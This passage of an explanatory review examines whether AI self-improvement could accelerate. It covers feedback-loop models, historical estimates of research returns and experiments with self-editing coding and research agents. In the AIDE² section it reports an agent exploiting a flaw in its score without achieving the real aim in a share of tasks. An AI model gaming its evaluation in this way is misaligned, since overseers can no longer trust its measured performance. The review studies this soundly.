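Suppose that *p* and *t* are 1, that *c*, *y* and *e* are each 0.3, and that β is 0.5. These numbers are invented, but they show how the loops combine:

| Loop | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI does more research | 0.3 × 1 / 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Revenue pays for larger training runs | 0.3 × 1 | 0.30 |
| Revenue pays for more research compute | 1 × 0.3 × 0.3 / 0.5 | 0.18 |
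| Total | | 1.08 |

The feedback loops can sustain acceleration together, even though none could alone. So even if software can't cause an intelligence explosion with a fixed supply of chips, AI progress could still sustain its own acceleration.

The loop through larger training runs doesn't require better algorithms, since more capable AI can raise revenue that pays for more training compute. But economic loops are slower than the software loop because they require building factories, power stations and data centres. A single company can increase its compute quickly by outbidding others for existing chips, while the world as a whole has to make more of them. Laboratories currently pay for much of their compute with investors' money, so in the short run the training loop depends on what investors expect AI to earn as well as on its actual revenue.

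### Narrow and broad capabilities

In these models, the capability that improves algorithms is the same one that earns revenue. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a version with two kinds of capability. Narrow capability is skill at finding better algorithms, and only this feeds back into self-improvement. Broad capability makes AI useful in the rest of the economy. The condition for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate doesn't include broad capability.

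For broad capability to accelerate too, better algorithms have to keep improving it. Suppose the feedback strength is 1.1, so algorithmic efficiency is accelerating, but each 1% rise in efficiency makes further gains 0.3% less effective at raising broad capability, perhaps because developers lack data on many kinds of work. Under Cunningham and colleagues' condition, broad capability accelerates only if these two numbers add up to more than 1. Here the total is 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8, so progress in broad capability would slow down while algorithms improved faster and faster.

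The division between the two won't be this clean. An acceleration might cover everything easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming. A system that optimised only for benchmarks could still discover a way of learning that helped with everything else. A narrow acceleration would also weaken the economic loops, because AI that was very good only at improving algorithms would earn less to spend on chips.

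### Recursive criticality and recursive gain

Two papers from 2026 define the threshold differently. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows an idea from the study of epidemics, where a disease spreads if each case causes more than one new case. Suppose a laboratory gets a small improvement that it would not otherwise have had. Burtsev's reproduction number indicates whether that extra lead grows or shrinks over later development cycles. It equals

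(boost to research from a gain in AI capability × share of the boost that survives development) / rate at which further progress gets harder

In the standard model, the boost is λ, progress gets harder at rate β, and all of the boost survives, so the reproduction number is *r*. Burtsev's version allows for losses between an AI's ideas and a working successor. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the reproduction number is 1.2, but it falls to 0.9 if only three-quarters of the boost survives testing, review and training. The same AI could therefore cause self-sustaining acceleration in one laboratory but not in another, depending on how much of the boost survives in each.

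In Burtsev's simplest model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. Rapid progress alone therefore doesn't show that AI is amplifying its own improvement, and a system that has just crossed the threshold may look like ordinary growth. Delay also limits acceleration. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a development cycle takes six months, extra resources can't make a lead grow by more than a factor of 1.5 per cycle, or 2.25 per year.

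Feedback can speed up progress substantially even below the threshold. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, reaching a high level of superhuman capability takes 96 years without feedback and 74 years with feedback that never reaches the threshold. In another scenario, where feedback slightly exceeds the threshold for a while, it takes 25 years. The constants are illustrative, so these are not forecasts.

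Burtsev also applies the criterion to groups of laboratories. Suppose a gain of 1 unit at either of two laboratories leads to a further gain of 0.7 there and, through published results, shared tools or staff who change jobs, 0.4 at the other. Alone, each laboratory's gains would die out, from 1 to 0.7 to 0.49. But if both start with a gain of 1, each next gains 1.1, and then 1.21. The industry can therefore be above the threshold even if every laboratory is below it. This supports part of Hanson's view, since an explosion need not be local, but measurements of one laboratory could miss it.

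*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes an AI system as having positive recursive gain if it helps to build a successor that is more efficient at making improvements. The successor must need less work for a similar improvement or get a bigger one from the same resources. Recursive self-improvement, in Sunehag's sense, requires this to continue from one system to the next.

This criterion excludes some cases of accelerating progress. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes 50% more computation than the last, but the number of chips doubles in between. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before, even though the systems are getting worse at improving themselves. Sunehag thinks progress can speed up in this way when more people and machines contribute and share their results. Whether returns are increasing also depends on whose work is counted. If AI takes over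 tasks from people, the human work per improvement can fall while the machine work rises, and progress speeds up if human work was limiting it.

### Which conclusions depend on the model

Cunningham et al. and Burtsev independently derived closely related thresholds from different models. In both models, progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, provided that better AI adds to research faster than the problems get harder. So Thorstad's point that good ideas become harder to find is a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, but ruling one out requires comparing the two rates.

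The prediction that growth becomes infinite is much more fragile. In the standard model, *A* becomes infinite in finite time whenever the feedback strength is above 1, but only because the model makes the rate of improvement a power of *A*. If the rate is instead *A* multiplied by its logarithm, the growth rate rises forever but *A* is finite at every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives an example in which the monthly growth rate starts at 10% and rises by 10 percentage points each month. Efficiency increases about 310-fold in the first year but never becomes infinite.

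No one can tell from today's feedback strength how the process will end, because it can change. A value of 1.1 could fall below 1 next year as compute runs short, and a value of 0.9 could rise above 1 as AI takes over more of the work. The trend in the measurements is therefore at least as important as their level.

As with chess ratings, whether capability is "accelerating" depends on the units. Taking logarithms doesn't change whether it becomes infinite, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. But some measures can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. If a system made no mistakes on a certain set of tasks, the average time between its mistakes would be infinite, but its accuracy would be 100%. METR's time horizon is somewhat similar, so an infinite horizon might mean only that a model had mastered the kinds of task in METR's tests.

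Self-improvement can have large effects even if feedback strength is not above 1. If automation made AI research ten times faster and the pace then stayed there, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old rate.

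## Evidence from history: brain evolution, research productivity and software progress

In the standard model, whether self-improvement accelerates depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The equations don't determine *r*, so researchers have tried to estimate it from past software progress and have looked for hints about it in the history of other technologies and the evolution of the human brain.

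### How long evolution took to improve the brain

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks what return an AI would get from using its thinking to improve the hardware and algorithms it thinks with. A sceptic might expect the return to fall very steeply, because on many problems in computer science each equal gain in performance takes several times as much computation as the one before. An AI that worked on itself might then soon make almost no further progress.

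Yudkowsky thinks human evolution is evidence against steeply diminishing returns to work on intelligence. If each step in intelligence took ten times as much work as the last, evolution should have needed about ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. But each step took roughly two million years. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", but says a fuller analysis reaches about the same conclusion.

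The comparison of the three brains is evidence about how quickly improvement gets harder. It isn't evidence about whether greater intelligence speeds up further improvement, because evolution didn't get better at improving brains as *Homo erectus* became more intelligent. The three brains had volumes of very roughly 450, 900 and 1,350 cubic centimetres, so each step added about the same amount.

If constant effort always adds the same amount, β is 1 in the standard model. Since λ is at most 1, *r* would also be at most 1, and brain size wouldn't have exploded even if our ancestors could have redesigned their own brains. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on a further claim, that the ability to do research rises faster than brain size. This is plausible, since apes with a third of our brain volume do no research, but culture makes the relationship hard to measure.

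The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that culture has driven human evolution and made our species smarter. If so, much of the difference between us and *Homo erectus* is accumulated know-how, and the return to a better brain alone is smaller than it looks. Selection for intelligence may also have become stronger as there was more to learn. The later step would then have been harder than the earlier one, even though both took the same time.

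Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson from culture. People invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the brain's basic algorithms. An AI could do the equivalent of all these things, so he expects it to improve much faster than civilization has. But the fact that people couldn't improve their brains doesn't show how much doing so would have helped.

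The evolutionary record makes it unlikely that each step towards human intelligence was many times harder than the last, but it is too crude to show whether *r* is 0.8 or 1.2.

### Chips and the wider economy

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues made the best-known measurements of research productivity in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. To estimate that number, they divided research spending by the pay of skilled workers, so that higher wages wouldn't count as more researchers.

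The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades. By 2014, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so productivity per researcher had fallen by a factor of 18. Across the US economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite the research behind these figures for agriculture and drug development, where steady progress has also needed many more researchers.

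These figures are strong evidence that ideas get harder to find, but they don't by themselves rule out acceleration, as the example of chips shows. Over about four decades, chip density doubled around 20 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, which gives an *r* of about 5. Each doubling of density took only about 15% more researchers than the last. If each had also doubled the number of researchers, as better software might if AI did the research, each doubling would have taken only 58% as long as the one before, provided the extra researchers didn't duplicate each other's work.

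Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, mention similar estimates for the cost of computing: an *r* of about 7 for hardware over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. They think both may be somewhat too high. Chip progress didn't explode despite these values because people still did most of the research.

Returns to research are far lower across the US economy than in chips. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Bloom and colleagues' figures give an *r* of about 0.32, and Epoch AI's own replication gives 0.25. At 0.32, each doubling of productivity takes almost nine times as much effort as the last, so doubling the number of researchers wouldn't be nearly enough to maintain the pace. Returns can therefore be far above or far below the threshold, depending on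 the field, and neither chips nor the whole economy is a good substitute for data on AI software.

### How to calculate *r* for software

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, provides a simple recent example, which needs only two growth rates:

- AI systems have become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, which is 1.33 doublings.
- The staff of leading AI laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold each year, which is 1.24 doublings.

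Dividing 1.33 by 1.24 gives an *r* of 1.07. This shortcut assumes that both growth rates have been steady.

The efficiency figure is the hardest to obtain. It combines four estimates. The most relevant one tracks how much computation a trained model needs to reach a fixed score on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, but it is inferred from the prices of a small set of open models over a short period. The other three concern the compute needed for training, which matters less here because the theory is about how many AI researchers a laboratory can run.

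Tadepalli's range for efficiency growth is about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. With the same growth in staff, the slowest rate would give an *r* of 0.49 and the fastest 2.35. Including uncertainty about staff gives a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, which spans rapid fading to rapid acceleration.

### Estimates from chess, vision and language

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much each improvement raises its rating. Epoch AI's researchers converted each gain into the extra computation that would have raised the rating by the same amount. They measured effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes, and estimated an *r* of 0.83. Because the tests are chess games between computers, this measure of effort includes compute as well as human work.

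For other fields, they had only an average rate of progress over several years and the number of people who had published relevant papers. With one data point per field, there is no way to check how well the model fits. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used a similar method in 2025, and Chan and colleagues rely on their results.

| Field | Source | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Epoch AI | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
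| Linear programming | Epoch AI | 1.1 | – |
| Computer vision | Epoch AI | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Epoch AI | 1.6 | – |
| Logic-problem solvers | Epoch AI | 3.5 | – |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| AI laboratories | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. The range for language models doesn't, but it relies on counting papers about language processing, and language models also use many ideas from other fields. For example, residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, came largely from computer vision. The true *r* would be higher if effort in those other fields grew more slowly than the paper count, and lower if it grew faster.

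People also disagree about which field is the best guide. Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess because it has the best data, while Eth and Davidson give more weight to computer vision because it is closer to the methods behind today's leading AI systems. The central estimate for chess is just below the threshold, and the one for vision is above it. Even the vision data measure how efficiently models are trained, not how efficiently they run, and the figure for reinforcement learning measures how much practice a system needs.

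Researchers may also bias the estimates upwards by choosing fields where they know that software has improved. Eth and Davidson cite a survey of many families of algorithms, nearly half of which had hardly improved over several decades, at least on large problems. They also use the survey to make a rough estimate of their own. The median family became 28% more efficient each year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the US grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives 4, and counting doublings instead gives about 3.6. But few programmers work on inventing faster algorithms, and Eth and Davidson warn against relying on their estimate.

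### Corrections as large as the estimates

Eth and Davidson start from values of *r* a little above 1 and adjust them for things that the data leave out. Including better ways to use a trained model, such as giving it tools, might raise *r* by up to a factor of two, because their benefits multiply with those of better training methods. Efficiency measures also leave out abilities that no amount of computing power would have given earlier systems, and including these might raise *r* by up to another factor of two. This gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. They then reduce it to about 0.5 to 2, because the past estimates come from years when hardware was growing, and an explosion driven by software alone would not have that growth.

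These adjustments are reasonable guesses, but nobody has measured them. Each is large enough to move most of the estimates in the table across the threshold.

Tadepalli objects to treating new abilities as extra efficiency, because that would imply that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead sets two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration. AI has to become cheaper to run fast enough for the number of automated researchers to keep growing, and it has to take over new research tasks fast enough that the tasks left for people don't hold up the rest. The slower of these two processes determines the outcome.

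To estimate how quickly AI takes over tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, then each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do, given the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to more compute. After correcting for this, the return is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), and again anything above 1 is enough.

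This result depends on AI research consisting of tasks like METR's, which people define in advance. If judgement about what to work on improves more slowly than the time horizon, the true return is lower.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing every input from its plausible range each time. Both conditions held in 49% of them, though Tadepalli stresses that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Knowing efficiency's true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

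Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all AI research, *r* stayed at Ho and Whitfill's values of 1.2 to 1.9, and nothing else limited progress, then progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The last condition is demanding, because AIs doing the research would also need compute for their experiments.

### When chips and researchers grow together

Laboratories bought many more chips while hiring more researchers. If the extra chips helped improve software, dividing progress by the growth in researchers alone overestimates *r*. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, which could mean that better hardware lets researchers explore more complex ideas.

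Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that experiments need, but we can use its figures to estimate how much this might matter. Suppose that research compute has grown 3.7-fold a year, an invented but not extreme figure, and that compute and staff matter equally. Total inputs then grew about 2.9-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and *r* falls from 1.07 to 0.85. As in Davidson and Houlden's model, a fixed supply of chips then halves the effective value, to 0.43. Ho and Whitfill think that compute's share is closer to two-thirds. That assumption cuts their estimates by a factor of three, leaving all of them below 1.

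Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, anyone with a laptop could experiment at that scale. Laboratories can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Researchers could therefore run more useful experiments on the same number of chips.

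Davidson has also suggested that the most important experiments may be those that use about as much compute as the largest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so laboratories can't do many more such experiments than before. If so, extra chips explain less of past progress than they seem to, and *r* needs less correction. But if research requires experiments of this size, a fixed supply of them could limit what even a huge number of AI researchers could achieve.

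### Two opposite answers about substitution

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily thinking can replace compute in AI research by looking at how laboratories respond to prices. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute and laboratories respond by using 2% more compute per employee, the elasticity of substitution is 2. If they don't change the mix, it is 0.

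Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories used so much more of it per employee that its share of their spending rose. From this, they estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58. At that elasticity, a shortage of compute wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion.

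A second version of the analysis replaced raw compute with frontier experiments, meaning experiments as large as the biggest training run. These became more expensive even as compute got cheaper. If a unit of compute costs a tenth as much as before but the largest run uses a hundred times as many units, an experiment of that size costs ten times as much. The laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as buyers do when something gets more expensive and they can't replace it. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra thinking adds nothing unless the laboratory can also run more frontier experiments.

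Whitfill and Wu show that whenever the elasticity is below 1 and compute is fixed, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. A constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI, which they consider fairly implausible. So the two versions of the analysis use the same observations but have opposite implications for an explosion.

The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. As a result, the number of frontier experiments a laboratory could run never changes in their data. They say this could make the estimate based on frontier experiments badly wrong. The estimate based on raw compute is also uncertain, because it drops from 2.58 to 0.89,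 just below the threshold, when they calculate the price of compute differently.

The right input to count is raw compute if small models predict large ones well, and frontier experiments if they predict them badly, as Bedau's account of emergence might suggest they do. Scaling laws are some evidence that small models predict well, but a new method may not behave as predictably as an existing one. Chan and colleagues regard the question as open.

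### Methods that work better at larger scales

Measurements of software progress may also depend on compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested many past improvements to language models one at a time. Improvements that help equally at every scale added up to only a small gain in small models, so the researchers looked for improvements whose benefits grow with compute.

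The researchers compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. They also tested a "retro" transformer without the improvements made since 2017. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with more compute. Another example is the 2022 finding by Hoffmann and colleagues that developers had been making models too large for the amount of training data they used.

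A new method might halve the compute needed for a small training run but cut it to an eighth for a run 10,000 times larger. A laboratory that moves from the small run to the large one would measure an eightfold gain in efficiency, or three doublings. Only one of those doublings would have been available at the original scale. The other two came from buying more chips, but an estimate of *r* that counts only researchers as an input would attribute them to research.

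With a fixed supply of chips, this source of measured progress would disappear. Eth and Davidson suggest that researchers may also have been making the easiest discoveries at each new scale, then moving to a larger one where nobody had looked. If they had to stay at one scale, the easy discoveries might run out faster than the historical record would lead us to expect.

A method that works best at large scales might still be discoverable at a small one. However, Josephson, who manages research at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the algorithmic changes that improve capabilities most at scale are roughly those that take the most compute to find and confirm. This fits the pessimistic version of Whitfill and Wu's analysis, but it describes how people have made discoveries so far. AI systems doing research might need fewer large experiments if they could think about each one for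 much longer.

### The case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill argue that more analysis of historical data won't help much, because the data are poor and researchers, chips and training data have all grown together. They think experiments are now the best way to make progress, since an experimenter can change one input and hold the others fixed. They suggest, for example:

- giving research teams different compute budgets at random, to see how much less the teams with small budgets discover;
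- testing whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones;
- combining old algorithms with new training data, and new algorithms with old data, to see how much of the progress came from each.

The last of these matters because an AI good at inventing algorithms may not be able to produce better data as easily. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity of substitution.

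Such experiments would also have limits. Testing a method at the largest scale takes as much compute as a leading laboratory uses to train its best model, so few organisations could do it. A trial with human teams would cover only modest changes in the ratio of thinking to compute. Full automation might increase the amount of thinking a thousandfold, and an elasticity measured in the trial might not hold over so large a change.

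Some of the missing information already exists inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide their research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. With those figures, Whitfill and Wu wouldn't have had to assume that every lab divided its compute in the same proportions for a decade.

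## Experiments with systems that improve their own code or training

Researchers can rerun a self-editing program several times from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a whole AI laboratory. They have built many such programs since 2025. These programs are tiny compared with the process that produces a leading AI model, but they can show whether Good's loop works and whether its gains grow or shrink from round to round.

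### From proof to trial and error

The best-known design is older than today's language models. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, described in *Gödel Machines*, which can change any part of its own code, but only once it has proved that the change would be useful. According to *2006* (2007), an overview of AI's history and prospects, its original software contains:

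- formal statements that describe the hardware and the software itself;
- whatever the designer knows about the machine's environment;
- a goal, in the form of a quantity to maximise;
- a proof searcher, which works through pairs of a proof and a program until it finds a proof that switching to that program would serve the goal better.

The machine may even replace the proof searcher, provided it can first prove that this would help.

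*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains why nobody has built an AI system that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. For example, giving a language model an extra tool for running tests sounds helpful, but it may confuse a model trained to use a different tool. No known proof could settle the matter in advance, as Bedau's account of weak emergence would lead us to expect. A machine that required such a proof would therefore go a very long time without improving itself.

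Later systems therefore propose a change, test it and keep it if it scores better. This approach lacks the guarantee and requires a test of every change.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Most of these systems edit the harness and leave the language model itself unchanged. The harness is the code around the model that gives it instructions and tools, manages its memory and determines when it tries again.

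The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round works like this:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
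3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt a further 140.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it works, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The fourth step matters because some changes help only later. Performance dropped twice in the line of agents that led to the best agent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on the coding benchmark SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the first agent. The run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues report significant fees for using the model. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to choose between agents, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Much of the gap between the two final scores is probably luck. An agent's score on 50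 tasks can easily be several points too high by chance, and a search that keeps the best of 80 agents tends to select one with such a score.

The improvements were sensible engineering. The agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to make several attempts at a task, and to have a model choose the best attempt. They also worked with models that the search hadn't used:

| SWE-bench score | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
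|---|---|---|
| First harness | 20.0% | 19.0% |
| Best harness found | 50.0% | 59.5% |

The newer model did no better than the older one with the first harness, but was almost ten points ahead with the improved harness. The agent's ability therefore depended on how the model and the harness worked together. Although this makes the ability emergent in the ordinary sense, a simple search still improved it a great deal.

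Zhang and colleagues kept the model fixed, along with the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. The best score kept rising during the run, but they don't report that it rose faster as the agents improved. They also leave open whether a longer run would have gained much more.

### Successors, and a comparison with equal budgets

SICA, a system from about the same time, also edits its own code. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how SICA uses the best agent so far to write the next version. The Huxley-Gödel Machine changed how the search chooses parents by judging each agent on the results of all its descendants (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). This makes sense only if an agent's own score is an imperfect guide to how well it can improve, whereas Zhang and colleagues had assumed that better coding means better self-improvement.

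Other projects have made more of the system editable. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions Hyperagents, in which the modification procedure can itself change, and *HELIX* (2026) proposes a cycle that changes the model and its harness together.

Published scores have risen quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) reports that SICA improved from 17% to 53% on a sample of SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 56.7% on a set of 60, and the system in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) scored 78.3% on a set of 60. But these systems used different language models, so the higher scores don't show that the self-improvement loops have become better.

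Darzi and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They gave every method the same number of test evaluations, 9,280 per run on Polyglot and 8,496 on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems. They ran each method 12 times and scored the final agents on tasks that the search had not used. Their own method tries to predict which edits will help before running them:

| Tasks solved | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | GPT-4o, Polyglot | Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | GPT-4o, HumanEval+ |
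|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 57.4% | 22.0% | 82.3% | 81.2% |
| Their method, 1 round | 60.1% | 25.2% | 83.8% | 82.3% |
| Their method, 24 rounds | 65.2% | 28.4% | 86.6% | 87.0% |
| Huxley-Gödel selection | 64.0% | 25.7% | 86.5% | 85.1% |

The gains are real but modest, and they slow down. The first round brought between 19% and 50% of the total gain, compared with about 4% if all 24 rounds had contributed equally. The measured percentages are rough because scores vary by several points from run to run, but all four are well above 4%.

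Much of the gain also needed hardly any recursion. To train their predictor, Darzi and colleagues tested 96 edited agents, each at most two edits away from the starting agent. The best of these achieved between 28% and 65% of the full search's gain.

The predictor also measures how much anyone can learn about a change without running it. Its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.18 to 0.34 with the measured results. A more intelligent system could probably do better, because the predictor is a very simple formula and the measurements were noisy. Even so, a search using these predictions matched or beat one that chose parents from test results alone. An agent's progress depends more on compute for testing when it is worse at predicting the results of changes.

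### An agent that does AI research

Skill at fixing software bugs is only loosely related to skill at improving AI. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore tested agents on AI research tasks. Their system, AIDE² from the company Weco AI, has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent improves a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, until it has spent a fixed amount of money. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the inner one. A rewrite is kept only if the new agent scores higher on hidden data, so an agent can't succeed just by exploiting the scores it sees.

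In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The company's production agent, the result of two years of human work, scored 0.749.

The accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The last five took about 16 steps each on average, with no sign of the waits getting shorter. The number of accepted rewrites is also a weak test of sustained progress. If 100 agents were drawn at random from an unchanging pool and graded in turn, about four, not counting the first, would on average beat every earlier one by luck. This run's seven is higher, but two other full runs of AIDE² accepted only two and four.

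Better evidence comes from four benchmarks that the loop never used, including one on weather forecasting. The final agent matched or beat the human-made one on all four. But on two of them, the agent from step 47 did better than the final agent from step 85, so it isn't clear that the second half of the run produced much general improvement.

One of the main changes was to stop sending the model its entire history at every step. This made prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks, which leaves money for more attempts. The discovery is valuable, but a loop can make it only once. In an unplanned result on a separate set of tasks, the agent exploited a flaw in its score without achieving the real aim in 32% of cases, down from 55%.

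Srikanth and colleagues kept the language models fixed, using Claude Opus 4.7 for the outer loop and Gemini 3 Flash for the inner one. They say that testing each rewritten agent cost far more than proposing it. Cheaper or faster thinking in the outer loop would therefore have saved little. This is some direct evidence for the bottleneck that Bedau's account suggests, at least at this scale.

The main run also used the same human-made agent to write every change. The inner agent kept getting better at AI research, but it never wrote the changes to itself. This progress was cumulative, but it was less than Good had in mind.

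### AlphaEvolve and the training of its own models

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Google DeepMind that improves other programs rather than its own harness. A person supplies a working program and a second program that scores it. Two Gemini models then propose changes. The smaller model produces many ideas quickly, and the larger one occasionally produces better ones. The system runs each new version, stores it with its score, and shows the models earlier successes when it asks for more changes. A problem may take thousands of proposals, and testing one can use around 100 hours of computing.

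AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. Its work on Google's own computing matters more for self-improvement. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the system sped up one operation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. It also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

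AlphaEvolve has thus sped up the training of the models it runs on, but only slightly. The two Gemini figures imply that the operation took up about 5% of training time, so even making it infinitely fast would have saved no more than that. If AlphaEvolve cut training time by another 1% for every new generation of Gemini, training efficiency would take about 70 generations to double. For progress to accelerate by itself, each saving would have to make later savings come proportionally faster, and Google DeepMind has published no measurement of whether this happens.

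Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve gets better results when it runs on better models, which is evidence for the other half of the loop. Better models lead to better discoveries, and those discoveries make models slightly cheaper to train. Nobody outside Google can say how large the combined effect is. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, reports that the system has become a regular tool for designing AI chips, and that it took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's short-term storage, a job that had previously taken people months. The update lists many separate successes rather than a series of rounds, so it doesn't show whether the gains grow or shrink from one round to the next.

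AlphaEvolve is also limited to problems whose solutions can be scored automatically. Novikov and colleagues therefore exclude problems that require experiments by hand, and people still choose what to optimise.

### Training on a model's own output

A model could also help train its successor by writing training data. This can go wrong even if the model makes no systematic mistakes. Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 sentences, one of which contains a rare construction, and learns every frequency exactly. It then writes 1,000 new sentences to train the next model. The chance that none of them contains the construction is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, and if it disappears, no later model can learn it from the data. After five generations, the chance that it has disappeared is about 73%.

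The rarest examples vanish first, and the output becomes increasingly uniform. *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a review of research on language models, describes this loss as an established experimental result. In the example, the loss happens because generated text replaces the original text. A developer can avoid it by keeping the original sentences in the training data, so that each new model can still learn the rare construction from them.

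Checking the generated data helps in a different way, by supplying information that the model lacked. Suppose a model gets 30% of problems right, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. About 90% of the accepted answers are then correct, so the successor learns from much better data than its parent normally produces. The rules of Go served as the checker for AlphaGo Zero, and automatic checks play the same role in reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

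Checking answers can keep errors from building up over generations, but it doesn't bring back rare correct answers, so preserving variety takes further effort. As described earlier, ordinary reinforcement learning can narrow the range of problems a model solves. Chen and colleagues avoided this by concentrating training on the problems the model rarely solved. Neither safeguard is easy to apply where no reliable checker exists, such as when judging whether a research question is worth asking.

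### How well models do AI research

For a loop of this kind to include training, the models have to be good at AI research. Anthropic gives each of its new models the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

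This is a very large improvement in under a year, but code that can run 52 times faster must have contained a great deal of waste. AlphaEvolve found only a 1% improvement in Gemini's training, which Google's engineers had already worked hard on. The models also all start from the same original code, and a model that started from the 52-times-faster version would have much less left to improve. The people at Anthropic who trained the newer models had far more to work with than one sped-up program, so the result shows that better models are better at this task, but not that the models' own speedups made them better.

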